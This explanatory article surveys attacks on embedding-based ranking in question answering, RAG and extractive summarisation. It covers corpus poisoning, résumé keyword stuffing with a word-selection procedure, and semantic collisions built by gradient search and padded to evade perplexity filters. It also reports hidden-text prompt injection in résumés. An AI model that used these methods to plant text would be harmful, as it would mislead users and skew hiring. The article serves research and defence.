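# Manipulating embedding-based ranking in question answering and extractive summarisation

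## How embeddings decide what is read, and who can interfere

Embedding-based ranking picks, from a large set of texts, the few closest in meaning to another text. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A program then scores the vectors by similarity, sorts the scores and keeps the texts with the highest ones. Question-answering systems use this step to find passages that might contain an answer. Extractive summarisers use it to choose which sentences of an article to copy into the summary. Text that isn't selected usually has no further influence on the output, because later steps don't receive it.

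This gives attackers a reason to target the selection step. Without changing the model, anyone who can add a text to the set, or change one already in it, can try to word it so that its vector gives it a high rank. Website owners did much the same to older search engines by stuffing pages with keywords.

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, treated document retrieval and extractive summarisation as two cases of one problem, since both score the similarity of two texts. Retrieval compares a query with a document, and summarisation compares a sentence with the content of the document around it.

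### Scoring and sorting

Two formulas do most of the scoring. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot p = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_dp_d$$

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The length $\lVert q \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $q$. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions, while the dot product can also grow with their lengths. When every vector has length 1, the two formulas give the same number.

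Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show a ranking. Suppose a query has the vector q = (0.6, 0.8) and two passages have the vectors p1 = (0.8, 0.6) and p2 = (0, 1). All three have length 1, so it doesn't matter which formula the system uses. The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. A system that keeps only the best passage (k = 1, where k is the usual symbol for the number kept) passes p1 to the next stage and drops p2.

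Suppose an attacker adds a third passage whose vector is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the query's. It scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 and takes the only place. Passage p1 still scores 0.96, but the system no longer passes it on. Any vector of length 1 within about 16 degrees of the query would also beat p1. Neither formula accounts for whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

If anything protects such systems in practice, it is that attackers write text and cannot set its vector directly. They have to search for a text whose vector lands near a chosen point, and much of the research on these attacks develops better ways to do this.

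### One question and one article, step by step

A dense retriever embeds the query and every passage separately and returns the passages with the highest-scoring vectors. The standard early example comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They split a copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, embedded each as a vector of 768 numbers, and stored the vectors in an index before any question arrived.

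"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it names an actor known for playing "the villain Sauron" but never uses the words "bad guy". A keyword-matching system would have trouble finding that passage, but a dense retriever can find it because training moves the vectors of questions closer to those of passages that answer them and away from others. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the dense retriever's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

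In a present-day system, the retriever embeds that question, compares the result with the 21 million stored vectors and keeps, say, the best 100 passages. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each retrieved passage together and reorders the list. Perhaps five passages remain. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the question and those five passages and writes an answer from them. Karpukhin and colleagues' own system ended more simply, with a model that copied a span of text from a passage.

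An attacker's text enters this chain at the start, in the collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to add it. If the collection comes from the internet, an attacker can edit Wikipedia pages, publish fake news or host a website, and an insider can add texts to a company's private database. Researchers call it corpus poisoning when an attacker adds texts so that the system retrieves them for chosen queries, without retraining any model. A planted passage (a text that an attacker has put into the collection or document) has to get through every later stage with the same wording, which may do well at one stage and badly at the next. The retriever compares the passage's vector with the query's, the reranker scores its words together with the question, and the language model uses it as evidence.

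Extractive summarisation has fewer steps than question answering. To summarise a thirty-sentence article in three sentences, the summariser embeds each sentence, scores it against the content of the whole article, and prints the three highest-scoring sentences word for word. Anyone who can add a sentence to the article can try to manipulate the summary. The added sentence competes with about 29 others, whereas a passage planted in Wikipedia competes with 21 million. If the sentence is selected, the attack has succeeded, because no other model processes the selection before a person reads it.

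### Embedding texts separately, or reading them together

In question answering, the retriever and the reranker score text differently, which matters to an attacker. The retriever, a bi-encoder, computes a separate vector for each text, f(a) and f(b), then compares the two. The reranker, a cross-encoder, joins the texts and computes a single score from the pair.

The first design exists because it needs much less computation. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared two ways to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Running the model on every pair takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the graphics processor they used. If the model instead embeds each sentence once, it needs only 10,000 runs, which take about 5 seconds, and the cosine comparisons add a hundredth of a second. A search system saves even more because it can embed its collection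 in advance and then needs only one new embedding per question.

Embedding two texts separately is less accurate than reading them together with a joint model, which can compare them word by word, because each text has to be compressed into a vector without any information about the other. When Reimers and Gurevych scored the similarity of arguments on a topic absent from training, the separate model's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower than the joint model's. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) also reports a setting in which separate models did consistently worse, though sometimes only slightly. The usual compromise, which *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval* (2023) also recommends, is to use a fast retriever to narrow the collection to a small set and a joint model to reorder it.

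A system that embeds texts separately gives an attacker a fixed target, because it computes a single vector for each passage before any question arrives. If that vector is close to the vectors of fifty related questions, one planted passage can rank highly for all fifty. A joint model scores each question and passage as a pair, so wording that raises a passage's score for one question may do nothing for another. Joint models can still be attacked, however. Song and colleagues defined their attack for a general similarity score that covers both designs, and an attacker who has the model's weights can use them to raise the score in either case. Because the two designs score passages differently, an attack tuned to a retriever may fail at the reranker behind it. An attack on the reranker, in turn, has no effect if the retriever never returns the passage.

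### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Results from two papers are comparable only if their threat models are comparable, and the threat models often differ too much.

The simplest aim is to promote one's own text by getting it into the top k for certain queries. An attacker can hide someone else's text in the same way, because each planted passage that enters the top k pushes another out. Other attacks aim to disrupt retrieval. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) mentions "blocker documents", planted for this purpose, among the variants in earlier work. A more ambitious attacker wants the system to answer a particular question with a particular falsehood. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls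 such attacks targeted and contrasts them with untargeted attacks, which try to make a system less reliable across many queries.

An attacker also needs some idea of what people will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, separate three cases: the attacker knows the exact queries, knows only their subject and has sample queries about it, or wants to reach almost any query. They consider the second case the realistic one, since someone spreading a rumour about a public figure wants to reach everyone who searches for that figure but can't predict how each person will phrase the query.

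There are two main levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can use them to calculate which change of wording would raise the score, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights. White-box access is plausible because many retrievers are public. Zou and colleagues note that NVIDIA's ChatRTX used a freely downloadable one by default, and Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of a single small embedding model by February 2025.

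"Black-box" means different things in different papers. Tran and colleagues use it for an attacker who can send queries to the retriever and see what comes back. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot do even that. Some papers use the term for an attacker who tunes a text on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one, which Tran and colleagues call "gray-box". The same success rate is much more worrying under the strictest of these definitions than under the loosest.

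Most of the research assumes that the attacker can add texts but cannot delete any or read the rest of the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif justify the assumption that the attacker cannot read the rest by arguing that collections such as Wikipedia change all the time. Other attackers only edit a text of their own that the system already ranks, as a shop might rewrite its product page. They can change less, since the text must still serve its ordinary purpose, but they don't have to trick anyone into accepting a new document.

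### Three numbers that measure success

The poisoning rate, the number of planted passages as a share of the whole collection, is often tiny. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted at most ten passages per topic in a collection of 8.8 million, a rate of about 0.0001%. The rate is a fair measure of how little an attacker has to write, but a poor guide to how much the planted passages influence the answer. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468, or about 0.0002% for each question, and their system gave the language model five passages. If the retriever returns all five planted passages, they make up 100% of the evidence.

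The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted queries for which at least one planted passage reaches the top k results. The answer success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The first is easier to measure, but an experiment by Zou and colleagues shows that it can be a poor stand-in for the second. As a baseline, they planted only copies of the target question. On all three of their datasets, the retriever returned every copy, yet the system gave the attacker's answer for only 2% to 6% of questions. When the planted passages were meaningless text optimised only for retrieval, at least 97% of them reached the top five on each dataset, but the answer success rate was between 1% and 3%. Those passages displaced genuine evidence, which may well have done harm, but they contained no false answer for the model to repeat.

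Even the answer success rate depends on how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the system's reply. They checked this measure by hand on Natural Questions and found it roughly right. With GPT-4 writing the answers, the automatic count for their black-box attack was 97% and the human count was 92%. Dahal and Xiong found a much wider gap. They planted one passage per question for 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and 60 replies contained the attacker's answer. A language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 more as uncertain. The different dataset and the automatic judge may explain part of the disagreement. The studies also differed in how many passages they planted. Zou and colleagues planted enough to fill the model's whole context, whereas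 Dahal and Xiong's single passage left room for four others that may have contradicted it. A reply that weighs both sides will mention the false answer without endorsing it.

Some of those mentions also had nothing to do with the attack. Before Dahal and Xiong planted anything, 17 of the 100 replies contained the string they were looking for. Afterwards 60 did, including 46 that had not contained it before. If a paper reports an answer success rate without the matching count for the clean collection, readers may therefore attribute the system's own mistakes to the attack.

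## Adding keywords to a résumé: the simplest attack on an embedding ranking

When a system only ranks texts, an attack's success is easy to measure by whether the attacker's text moves up the list. In *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021) attacked a program that ranks job applicants' résumés against a job description. Their attack only adds words to one résumé. Anyone who can run the embedding model can carry it out, because it doesn't need the model's gradients, which other attacks use to build their text.

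The program ranks résumés by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the job description's, so the job description acts as the query and the résumés as the passages. Samadi and colleagues say summarisation and question-answering systems are open to the same approach, but they tested neither. Unlike most people attacking a question-answering system, an applicant knows the exact query, because the employer publishes the job description.

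### Choosing the words

Samadi and colleagues argue that the obvious attack, copying as many words as possible from the job description, may not work well. Applicants can't credibly claim skills they don't have, and a random word from the description doesn't always raise the score. Their method therefore searches for the words most worth adding.

It starts with the job description alone. The attacker removes common words such as "the", embeds the remaining text, then deletes one word at a time and embeds the text again. If f is the embedding model, J the job description and J − w the same text without the word w, each word gets the score

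$$s_1(w) = \cos\big(f(J),\, f(J - w)\big)$$

A low score means that deleting the word moved the vector a long way, so the word strongly affects how the model represents the job. The attacker keeps the fifty lowest-scoring words.

The attacker then tries each of the fifty words on a particular résumé R, adding one at a time and measuring how close the result is to the job description:

$$s_2(w) = \cos\big(f(R + w),\, f(J)\big)$$

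This time the best words are those with the highest scores. The new order can differ from the old one, since a résumé that already mentions Python five times probably gains little from a sixth mention. The attacker then adds the top n words. The same procedure works for phrases if the attacker deletes and adds two or three neighbouring words at a time.

The attack takes very little computation. For a job description with 300 different words, the attacker computes about 300 embeddings in the first step and 50 in the second, and doesn't need to see any other applicant's résumé. But the attacker tests each word separately, and so doesn't check how well the chosen words work together.

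Samadi and colleagues intend applicants to pick only the words that match their real skills, but in the experiments a program added the best n words whether or not the applicant had those skills. The results therefore apply to applicants willing to claim anything on the list.

*Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) uses a similar search for an honest purpose. To explain why a search system didn't rank someone as an expert, it finds skills that would change the result if that person had them.

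### How far the résumés rose

Samadi and colleagues collected 100 real computer science résumés from LinkedIn, GitHub and personal websites, with equal numbers at bachelor's, master's and doctoral level. They picked 50 job descriptions at random from more than 10,000 on the job site Indeed. For each of the 5,000 pairs of résumé and job description, they added 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words or phrases to the résumé, left the other 99 résumés unchanged and ranked all 100 again.

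The attack targeted two versions of the ranking program. One used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector of 512 numbers. The other used TF-IDF, an older method that gives every word in the vocabulary its own entry in the vector. Each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the text, multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents.

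With the encoder, the altered résumé rose by 16 places on average, and more than 65 of the 100 résumés rose by more than 10 places on average. With TF-IDF, the average rise was about 25 places, and more than 85 résumés rose by more than 10. Samadi and colleagues don't state how many added words these overall averages cover.

A résumé's starting rank limits how far it can rise, so one in fifth place can rise by only four places. If every altered résumé moved to the top, the average rise would be 49.5 places. The rise of 16 places with the encoder is about a third of that maximum, and the rise of 25 with TF-IDF is about half.

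The experiment's design probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in a mixed pool of applicants. All the résumés came from one field, so their scores may have been close together, and a small gain could then move a résumé past many others. The experiment also had only one applicant cheat at a time. If all 100 had used the method, the average change in rank would have been zero, because a résumé can only gain places that others lose.

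Samadi and colleagues also report no comparison with words picked at random from the job description, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from careful selection and how much an applicant could get by following the usual advice to tailor a résumé to the job.

### Single words and phrases

The number of words in each added phrase strongly affected how far the résumé rose in the ranking, and the pattern differed between the two methods. The table gives the average rise in places.

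| What the attacker added | Single words | Two-word phrases | Three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 additions, Universal Sentence Encoder | 12 | 21 | 25 |
| 20 additions, Universal Sentence Encoder | 18 | 29 | 33 |
| 10 additions, TF-IDF | 48 | 32 | 37 |

Adding ten single words to a résumé raised its TF-IDF ranking by an average of 48 places out of a possible 49.5, which puts the typical altered résumé in second or third place. Samadi and colleagues compare this with the effect of twenty additions on the encoder's ranking. If the printed numbers are right, that comparison understates the difference between the two methods, because ten single words gained 12 places against the encoder.

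Adding single words works well against TF-IDF because each word affects the similarity separately and word order doesn't matter. Suppose a job description contains only "Python", with a weight of 3, and "Kubernetes", a rarer word with a weight of 4. Its vector is (3, 4). A résumé that mentions only Python has the vector (3, 0), and the cosine similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.60. If the applicant adds "Kubernetes" once, the résumé's vector becomes (3, 4) and the similarity rises to 1. If the applicant instead adds "Excel", which isn't in the job description and also has a weight of 3, the similarity falls to about 0.42 because the résumé's vector gets longer but its dot product with the job description's vector stays the same.

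The encoder computes all 512 numbers from the whole text instead of keeping a separate entry for each word, so the effect of "learning" depends on whether "machine" comes before it. Samadi and colleagues suggest that this is why phrases work better than single words, since a phrase keeps the job description's word order.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because ten two-word phrases also add twice as many words as ten single words. A fairer comparison is with twenty single words, which gained 18 places, while the ten phrases gained 21. Most of the phrases' advantage in the table's first row therefore seems to come from adding more text.

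With TF-IDF, phrases surprisingly did worse than single words, even though they added more text from the job description. Samadi and colleagues' explanation is that TF-IDF ignores context, which explains why phrases had no extra benefit but not why they did worse. Phrases may have done worse because they overlap. If "Kubernetes" has a large weight, the phrase that ends with it and the phrase that begins with it both score well, so the attacker uses two of the ten additions on the same word.

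Adding more text eventually stopped helping against the encoder. Adding fifty two-word phrases raised a résumé by about 28 places, slightly less than adding twenty did. An attacker who adds all fifty candidates includes the weak ones too, instead of selecting the best for that résumé.

### Attacking without the model

These results assume a white-box attacker. Samadi and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who can submit résumés and see whether the program accepts them or where it ranks them. For this attacker, they trained a neural network to predict which words to add to a résumé based on the words already in it.

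In the simpler test, the program accepted or rejected résumés by a fixed rule, such as whether the word "Python" appeared. The network chose from the 20 most common words in the data, and its suggestions raised the acceptance rate from 20% to about 100%. This is weak evidence about embedding-based ranking, since the program didn't use embeddings and the network only had to learn which common words satisfied the rule.

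The harder test did use the Universal Sentence Encoder. Samadi and colleagues made 10,000 résumés by joining the top halves of their 100 originals to the bottom halves, and the network had to suggest fifty words for each. More than 200 résumés then rose by over 400 places. If the ranking contained all 10,000 résumés, 400 places is 4% of the list. The test résumés may also have been too similar to the training résumés. The researchers don't mention keeping the halves separate when they divided the data. If they didn't, the training data probably included both halves of almost every test résumé.

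The training data is a larger problem. The network learned which words to suggest from a correct list of fifty words for each training résumé. Samadi and colleagues made those lists with their white-box method, which runs the encoder, and a black-box attacker doesn't have the encoder. Testing fifty candidate words on each of 10,000 résumés through the employer's own system would take 500,000 submissions. In the published version of the paper, Samadi and colleagues also acknowledge that a real applicant can't see the ranking at all. The test shows that a network can learn to imitate the white-box attack, but an attacker may still need the encoder to train it.

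The preprint's accuracy figures for the network also seem to contain a mistake. Precision is the share of suggested words that were correct, and recall is the share of correct words that the network suggested. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The preprint reports a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82 for the simpler test, and 0.62, 0.68 and 0.75 for the harder one. Neither set is possible, because F1 always lies between precision and recall or equals both. Both sets fit the formula if the precision and F1 values are swapped. A precision of 0.82 with a recall of 0.60 gives an F1 of 0.69, and 0.75 with 0.62 gives 0.68.

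### Does it work on current hiring systems?

Many recent hiring systems still use the scoring method that Samadi and colleagues attacked. *ConFit v2* (2025) embeds a whole résumé and a whole job post and compares them by cosine similarity. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this method as the core of modern candidate matching and uses it with EmbeddingGemma, a recent open model, fine-tuned on pairs of jobs and résumés.

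Other systems add a second method to the embedding ranking. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) combines embeddings with full-text search, and *ConFit v3* (2026) uses a language model to reorder the 20 résumés that the embedding model ranks highest. In *ConFit v3*, a résumé that rose from 30th place to 14th would therefore be included in the reordering.

These papers are about better or fairer matching. No one appears to have repeated the 2021 keyword test on a current embedding model, so we don't know whether the average rise would still be 16 places. The weakness probably remains, because a résumé's vector still depends on text that the applicant controls. Full-text search could help the attacker, since it ranks résumés higher for matching words, much as TF-IDF does. *Synapse* (2026) combines dense retrieval with a tool that repeatedly rewrites a résumé to improve its match, which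 is close to an automated version of the attack.

However, at least one paper, *Enhanced Resume Screening for Smart Hiring*, describes a ranking based on Sentence-BERT embeddings as resistant to keyword stuffing. Its main evidence is 90% accuracy on 223 résumés, which doesn't measure resistance to an attack. The 2021 results suggest that an encoder is harder to manipulate than word counts, but they are a long way from showing that it is safe.

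Real applicants do try to manipulate these systems. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white words on a white page. The search flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%, although manual checks suggest that roughly one in seven of these was a false alarm. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid skills, experience or other job-related text and contained no instructions to a language model. Some of these attempts dated from 2019, before language models were common in hiring. The study didn't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone pass screening.

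Tests of language models as screeners give mixed results. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hid keywords from the job description in candidates' profiles. They counted a success when the model moved a candidate up at least one level on a three-level scale: "not a match", "potential match" and "strong match". On ten of the twelve model settings, this worked for between 6.6% and 22.5% of candidates. With minimal reasoning, it worked for 82.4% on GPT-5 and 93.7% on GPT-5 Mini, but with high reasoning it worked for only 9.1% on GPT-5 Mini. These models read the job description and the profile together, so we can't tell from these figures how an embedding ranking would respond.

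Adding keywords may help an applicant less when others do it too. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. It reliably improved an applicant's rank when the résumés were similar in quality and few applicants used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. Samadi and colleagues tested résumés from a single field with only one applicant cheating at a time, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

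Defences against hidden text and hidden instructions offer little protection from keywords in plain view. Zhang and colleagues' detectors look for text that software extracts but a reader can't see, and Samadi and colleagues' attack doesn't need to hide anything. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) cut the success rate of requests embedded in résumés from about 96% to below 6%, partly by marking the résumé as evidence and not as a source of instructions. A screener that follows this rule perfectly will still count an added skill as evidence, because it isn't an instruction. To reject it, someone has to check whether the applicant has the skill.

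## Unrelated text that scores as similar: one attack on four tasks

Keywords copied from a job description are related to the job, but Song and colleagues showed that a model can also score a text as highly similar to a target when the two are unrelated. They call such a text a semantic collision. One method produced collisions for four tasks, including document retrieval and extractive summarisation, so the paper is direct evidence that these two tasks share a weakness.

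A collision is a text that the model scores as a close match for another text, even though their meanings are completely different. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which an attacker changes a text so slightly that its meaning stays the same, yet the model's output changes. For example, swapping one synonym might make a film review lose its "positive" label. Collisions suit an attacker who wants to rank highly, because the text can carry its own message, such as an advertisement.

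### Searching with mixtures of words

The attacker has the model's weights, knows the exact target, which may be a search query or a whole article, and tries to find the text of a given length that the model scores highest against it. BERT, the language model behind most of the systems in the study, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so there are more than 10^89 possible texts of 20 words. The attacker can't use gradients to search these texts directly, because a gradient describes how the score changes when a number changes slightly, and words can't be changed by small amounts.

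Song and colleagues get round this by letting each position in the text hold a mixture of words. Position t has a list of numbers z_t, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the list into probabilities:

$$\check{c}_{t,w} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,w}/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_{t,v}/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the largest number. For a vocabulary of three words with the numbers 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first word has more than 99.99%. The model receives the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, in place of a single word's vector. The score now changes smoothly with every number, so the attacker can repeatedly compute the gradient and move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score.

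A beam search then converts the mixtures into real words from left to right, because only real words can be typed into a web page. At each position it takes the K words with the largest numbers and tries each one after the words it has already chosen, leaving the later positions as mixtures. It keeps the B texts with the highest scores and moves to the next position. Taking the most probable word at every position would be quicker but works less well, because it ignores the neighbouring words. With K = 30, B = 10 and 20 positions, the settings for one of the datasets, the search runs the model at most 6,000 times.

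If the score can still rise, the attacker turns each chosen word back into a mixture and starts again. The chosen word gets a probability of 0.9 in its mixture, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.1. Making a collision took 10 to 60 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

### Trading similarity for fluency

This search produces strings of unconnected words, which Song and colleagues call "aggressive" collisions and which the table below lists as unconstrained. A reader would notice them at once. So would a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. To get past such a filter, the attacker adds a second goal:

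$$\max_{c}\;(1-\beta)\,S(x,c) + \beta \log P(c)$$

Here x is the target, c the collision, S the score from the attacked model and P(c) the probability that a separate language model assigns to c. The attacker chooses β, between 0 and 1. Suppose a garbled text has a similarity of 0.95 and a log-probability of −180, while a fluent one has 0.80 and −60. With β = 0, the garbled text scores higher. With β = 0.05, the fluent text scores higher, with a total of 0.76 − 3 = −2.24 against 0.90 − 9 = −8.10 for the garbled one. Even a small β can change which text scores higher because log-probabilities are much larger in magnitude than similarities.

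Song and colleagues pursued this objective in two ways. For "natural" collisions, a language model writes the text one word at a time. Before each word, a few gradient steps shift the model's probabilities towards words that raise the similarity score, and the search ranks the most likely candidates by the formula above. The results are mostly grammatical but pointless English.

For "regularised aggressive" collisions, or "padded" collisions in plainer terms, the attacker returns to the mixtures and adds a penalty for improbable text. Language models give low perplexity to common words repeated over and over, so the search also fills part of the text, such as its second half, with words like "of", "to" and "the". Padded collisions are even harder to read than the unconstrained ones, but their perplexity is lower, so a text can pass a perplexity filter without being readable.

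### How unrelated the collisions were

To keep collisions unrelated to the target, Song and colleagues removed the target's content words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to the target. They checked the results with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings and ranges from −1 to 1. Collisions averaged between −0.48 and −0.09, while genuine matches averaged between 0.14 and 0.68.

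Some related words got past the rule. Among the printed examples for a question about losing weight, one collision contains "fitness" and another contains "fat" and "burner". Neither would pass as a paraphrase of the question, but they aren't entirely unrelated to it. The rule also restricts the attack more than necessary, since a real attacker has no reason to avoid the target's own words.

### The four tasks

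The table shows how often each kind of collision succeeded. The baseline is HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to pick which word to swap next.

| Task and attacked model | What counts as success | HotFlip | Unconstrained | Padded | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of news sentences, BERT | Score above 0.5 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrases of Quora questions, RoBERTa | Score above 0.5 | 54.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
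| Document retrieval, Birch | Article in top 10 | 0.0% | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| Choosing a reply, bi-encoder | Ranked first | 78.5% | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Choosing a reply, poly-encoder | Ranked first | 73.1% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| Summarisation, PreSumm | Ranked first | 67.9% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |
| Summarisation, PreSumm | Ranked in top 3 | 96.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.7% |

**Paraphrases.** The attacked models process two sentences together and estimate the probability that they mean the same thing. A question-and-answer site such as Quora can use these estimates to merge duplicate questions, and a collision could put spam in front of people who follow the original question. Song and colleagues attacked 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets.

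On the news sentences, natural collisions did slightly better than unconstrained ones, which is odd because they have to satisfy an extra constraint. The dataset may partly explain this. Its non-paraphrases are also pairs of similar news sentences, so the model had little chance to learn to recognise unrelated pairs. It's hard to say how much the optimisation contributed to the 98.6% without knowing how often ordinary unrelated sentences score above 0.5.

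**Document retrieval.** Birch is a search system with two stages. Keyword matching with BM25 and a related formula first picks 1,000 candidate articles. A BERT model then reads the query together with each sentence of an article, and the final score combines the two stages:

$$\gamma\, S_{\text{BM25}} + (1-\gamma)\sum_i \kappa_i\, S(q, s_i)$$

The query is q, the article's sentences are s_i, and γ and κ_i are fixed weights. A single sentence with a very high score can therefore raise the whole article's score. For 50 search topics, Song and colleagues took newspaper articles that Birch had ranked between 900th and 1,000th and inserted collisions into them. The collisions contained none of the query's words, so they affected the ranking only through BERT. With unconstrained collisions, 49.9% of these irrelevant articles reached the top 10 and 86.7% reached the top 100.

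BERT reranks the 1,000 candidates in this system, and every altered article was already among them, so the experiment doesn't show that a collision can get an article onto that list. The 49.9% is a share of articles, not queries, so it is a different measure from the retrieval success rate. The articles were probably altered one at a time, like the résumés in the keyword attack, because only ten can be in the top 10 at once.

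Natural collisions moved only 12.3% of articles into the top 10, though 60.6% reached the top 100. Song and colleagues suggest that short topics with narrow meanings, such as "heroic acts", make fluent collisions harder to generate.

**Choosing a reply.** Given a conversation from the Persona-Chat dataset, the system picks the next line from 20 candidates. One version is a bi-encoder that scores candidates by dot product. The other is a poly-encoder, which keeps several vectors for the conversation and weights them differently for each candidate. The attack worked almost equally well against both, and unconstrained collisions ranked first more than 99% of the time with either version.

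**Summarisation.** PreSumm, which Yang Liu and Mirella Lapata published in 2019, uses BERT to make a vector φ_i for each sentence of an article. A second network, f, adjusts each vector in light of all the others, and a list of learned weights, u, turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S_i = \text{sigmoid}\big(u^\top f(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)_i\big)$$

Song and colleagues inserted a collision into each of 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. PreSumm ranked the unconstrained collision first in 99.4% of articles and in the top three in all of them. When the collision had to read naturally, PreSumm ranked it first in only 30.4% of articles, but a summariser that copies out the three top-ranked sentences would still have included it in 77.7% of summaries.

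The ban on the target's words may explain much of the drop. For this task the target is a whole article, so the ban covers every content word in it, and it's hard to write a fluent sentence that suits the article without those words. Song and colleagues don't say where in the article they put the collision, or how often PreSumm would have picked an ordinary unrelated sentence in the same place. Some of the 77.7% may therefore not be due to the optimisation.

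### A weakness wider than cosine similarity

The attack succeeded against all of these models, although none ranks texts by cosine similarity. Several read both texts together, and PreSumm uses a learned sentence scorer. The attack works because it needs only a score that changes smoothly with the model's numeric inputs. A model still produces such a score when a learned scorer replaces cosine similarity or a joint model replaces separate embeddings.

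A minimum score wouldn't help much either, because any cut-off low enough to keep most of the genuine matches would also keep most of the unconstrained collisions. Song and colleagues found that these collisions scored higher on average than the genuine matches on every task. On the Quora questions, they averaged 0.98, against 0.90 for real paraphrases. With PreSumm, they averaged 0.69, against 0.51 for the sentences labelled as the correct summary.

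### Does a collision work on another model?

Song and colleagues tested whether a collision made on one model also worked on another. They did this for paraphrases and replies, but not for retrieval or summarisation. They describe the success rate as 40% to 70% when both models came from the same pretrained base, but the exact range for their own methods was 38.9% to 77.4%. HotFlip had a lower success rate in each comparison.

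Many collisions failed on models even slightly different from the one they were made for. Of the unconstrained collisions, 64.5% still worked on another BERT trained on the same task with a different random seed. None worked on RoBERTa, which has a similar architecture but was pretrained separately and uses a different vocabulary.

In some later studies, attacks transferred less well to other models. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used HotFlip to make passages on each of seven dense retrievers and tested them on the others. Most success rates were 0.0%. One of the seven was a fine-tuned version of another, so even a shared base offered little help. The test was also harder than the one in 2020, since each passage had to reach the top 20 in a collection of 2.7 million. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*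 (2025) also reports that HotFlip's success rate fell from 71.2% on the original retriever to 0.0% on others, although some methods that don't use gradients remained partly effective.

Transfer failed completely between BERT and RoBERTa, but a third study found that it can work between unrelated models, though unevenly. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one text per query in a collection of financial questions and answers and counted how often it reached the top five. Each text began with a trigger, a short string optimised only for ranking. Triggers made on one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked well on others in the same family, but those made on the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers made on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average and more than 60% of the time on seven of the eight models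 tested. Those seven include several with different architectures and, apparently, OpenAI's own model.

Model similarity still seems to affect how well attacks transfer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) attacked semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question's vector is close enough to an old one's. Its collisions also tended to transfer better between models with similar architectures and training.

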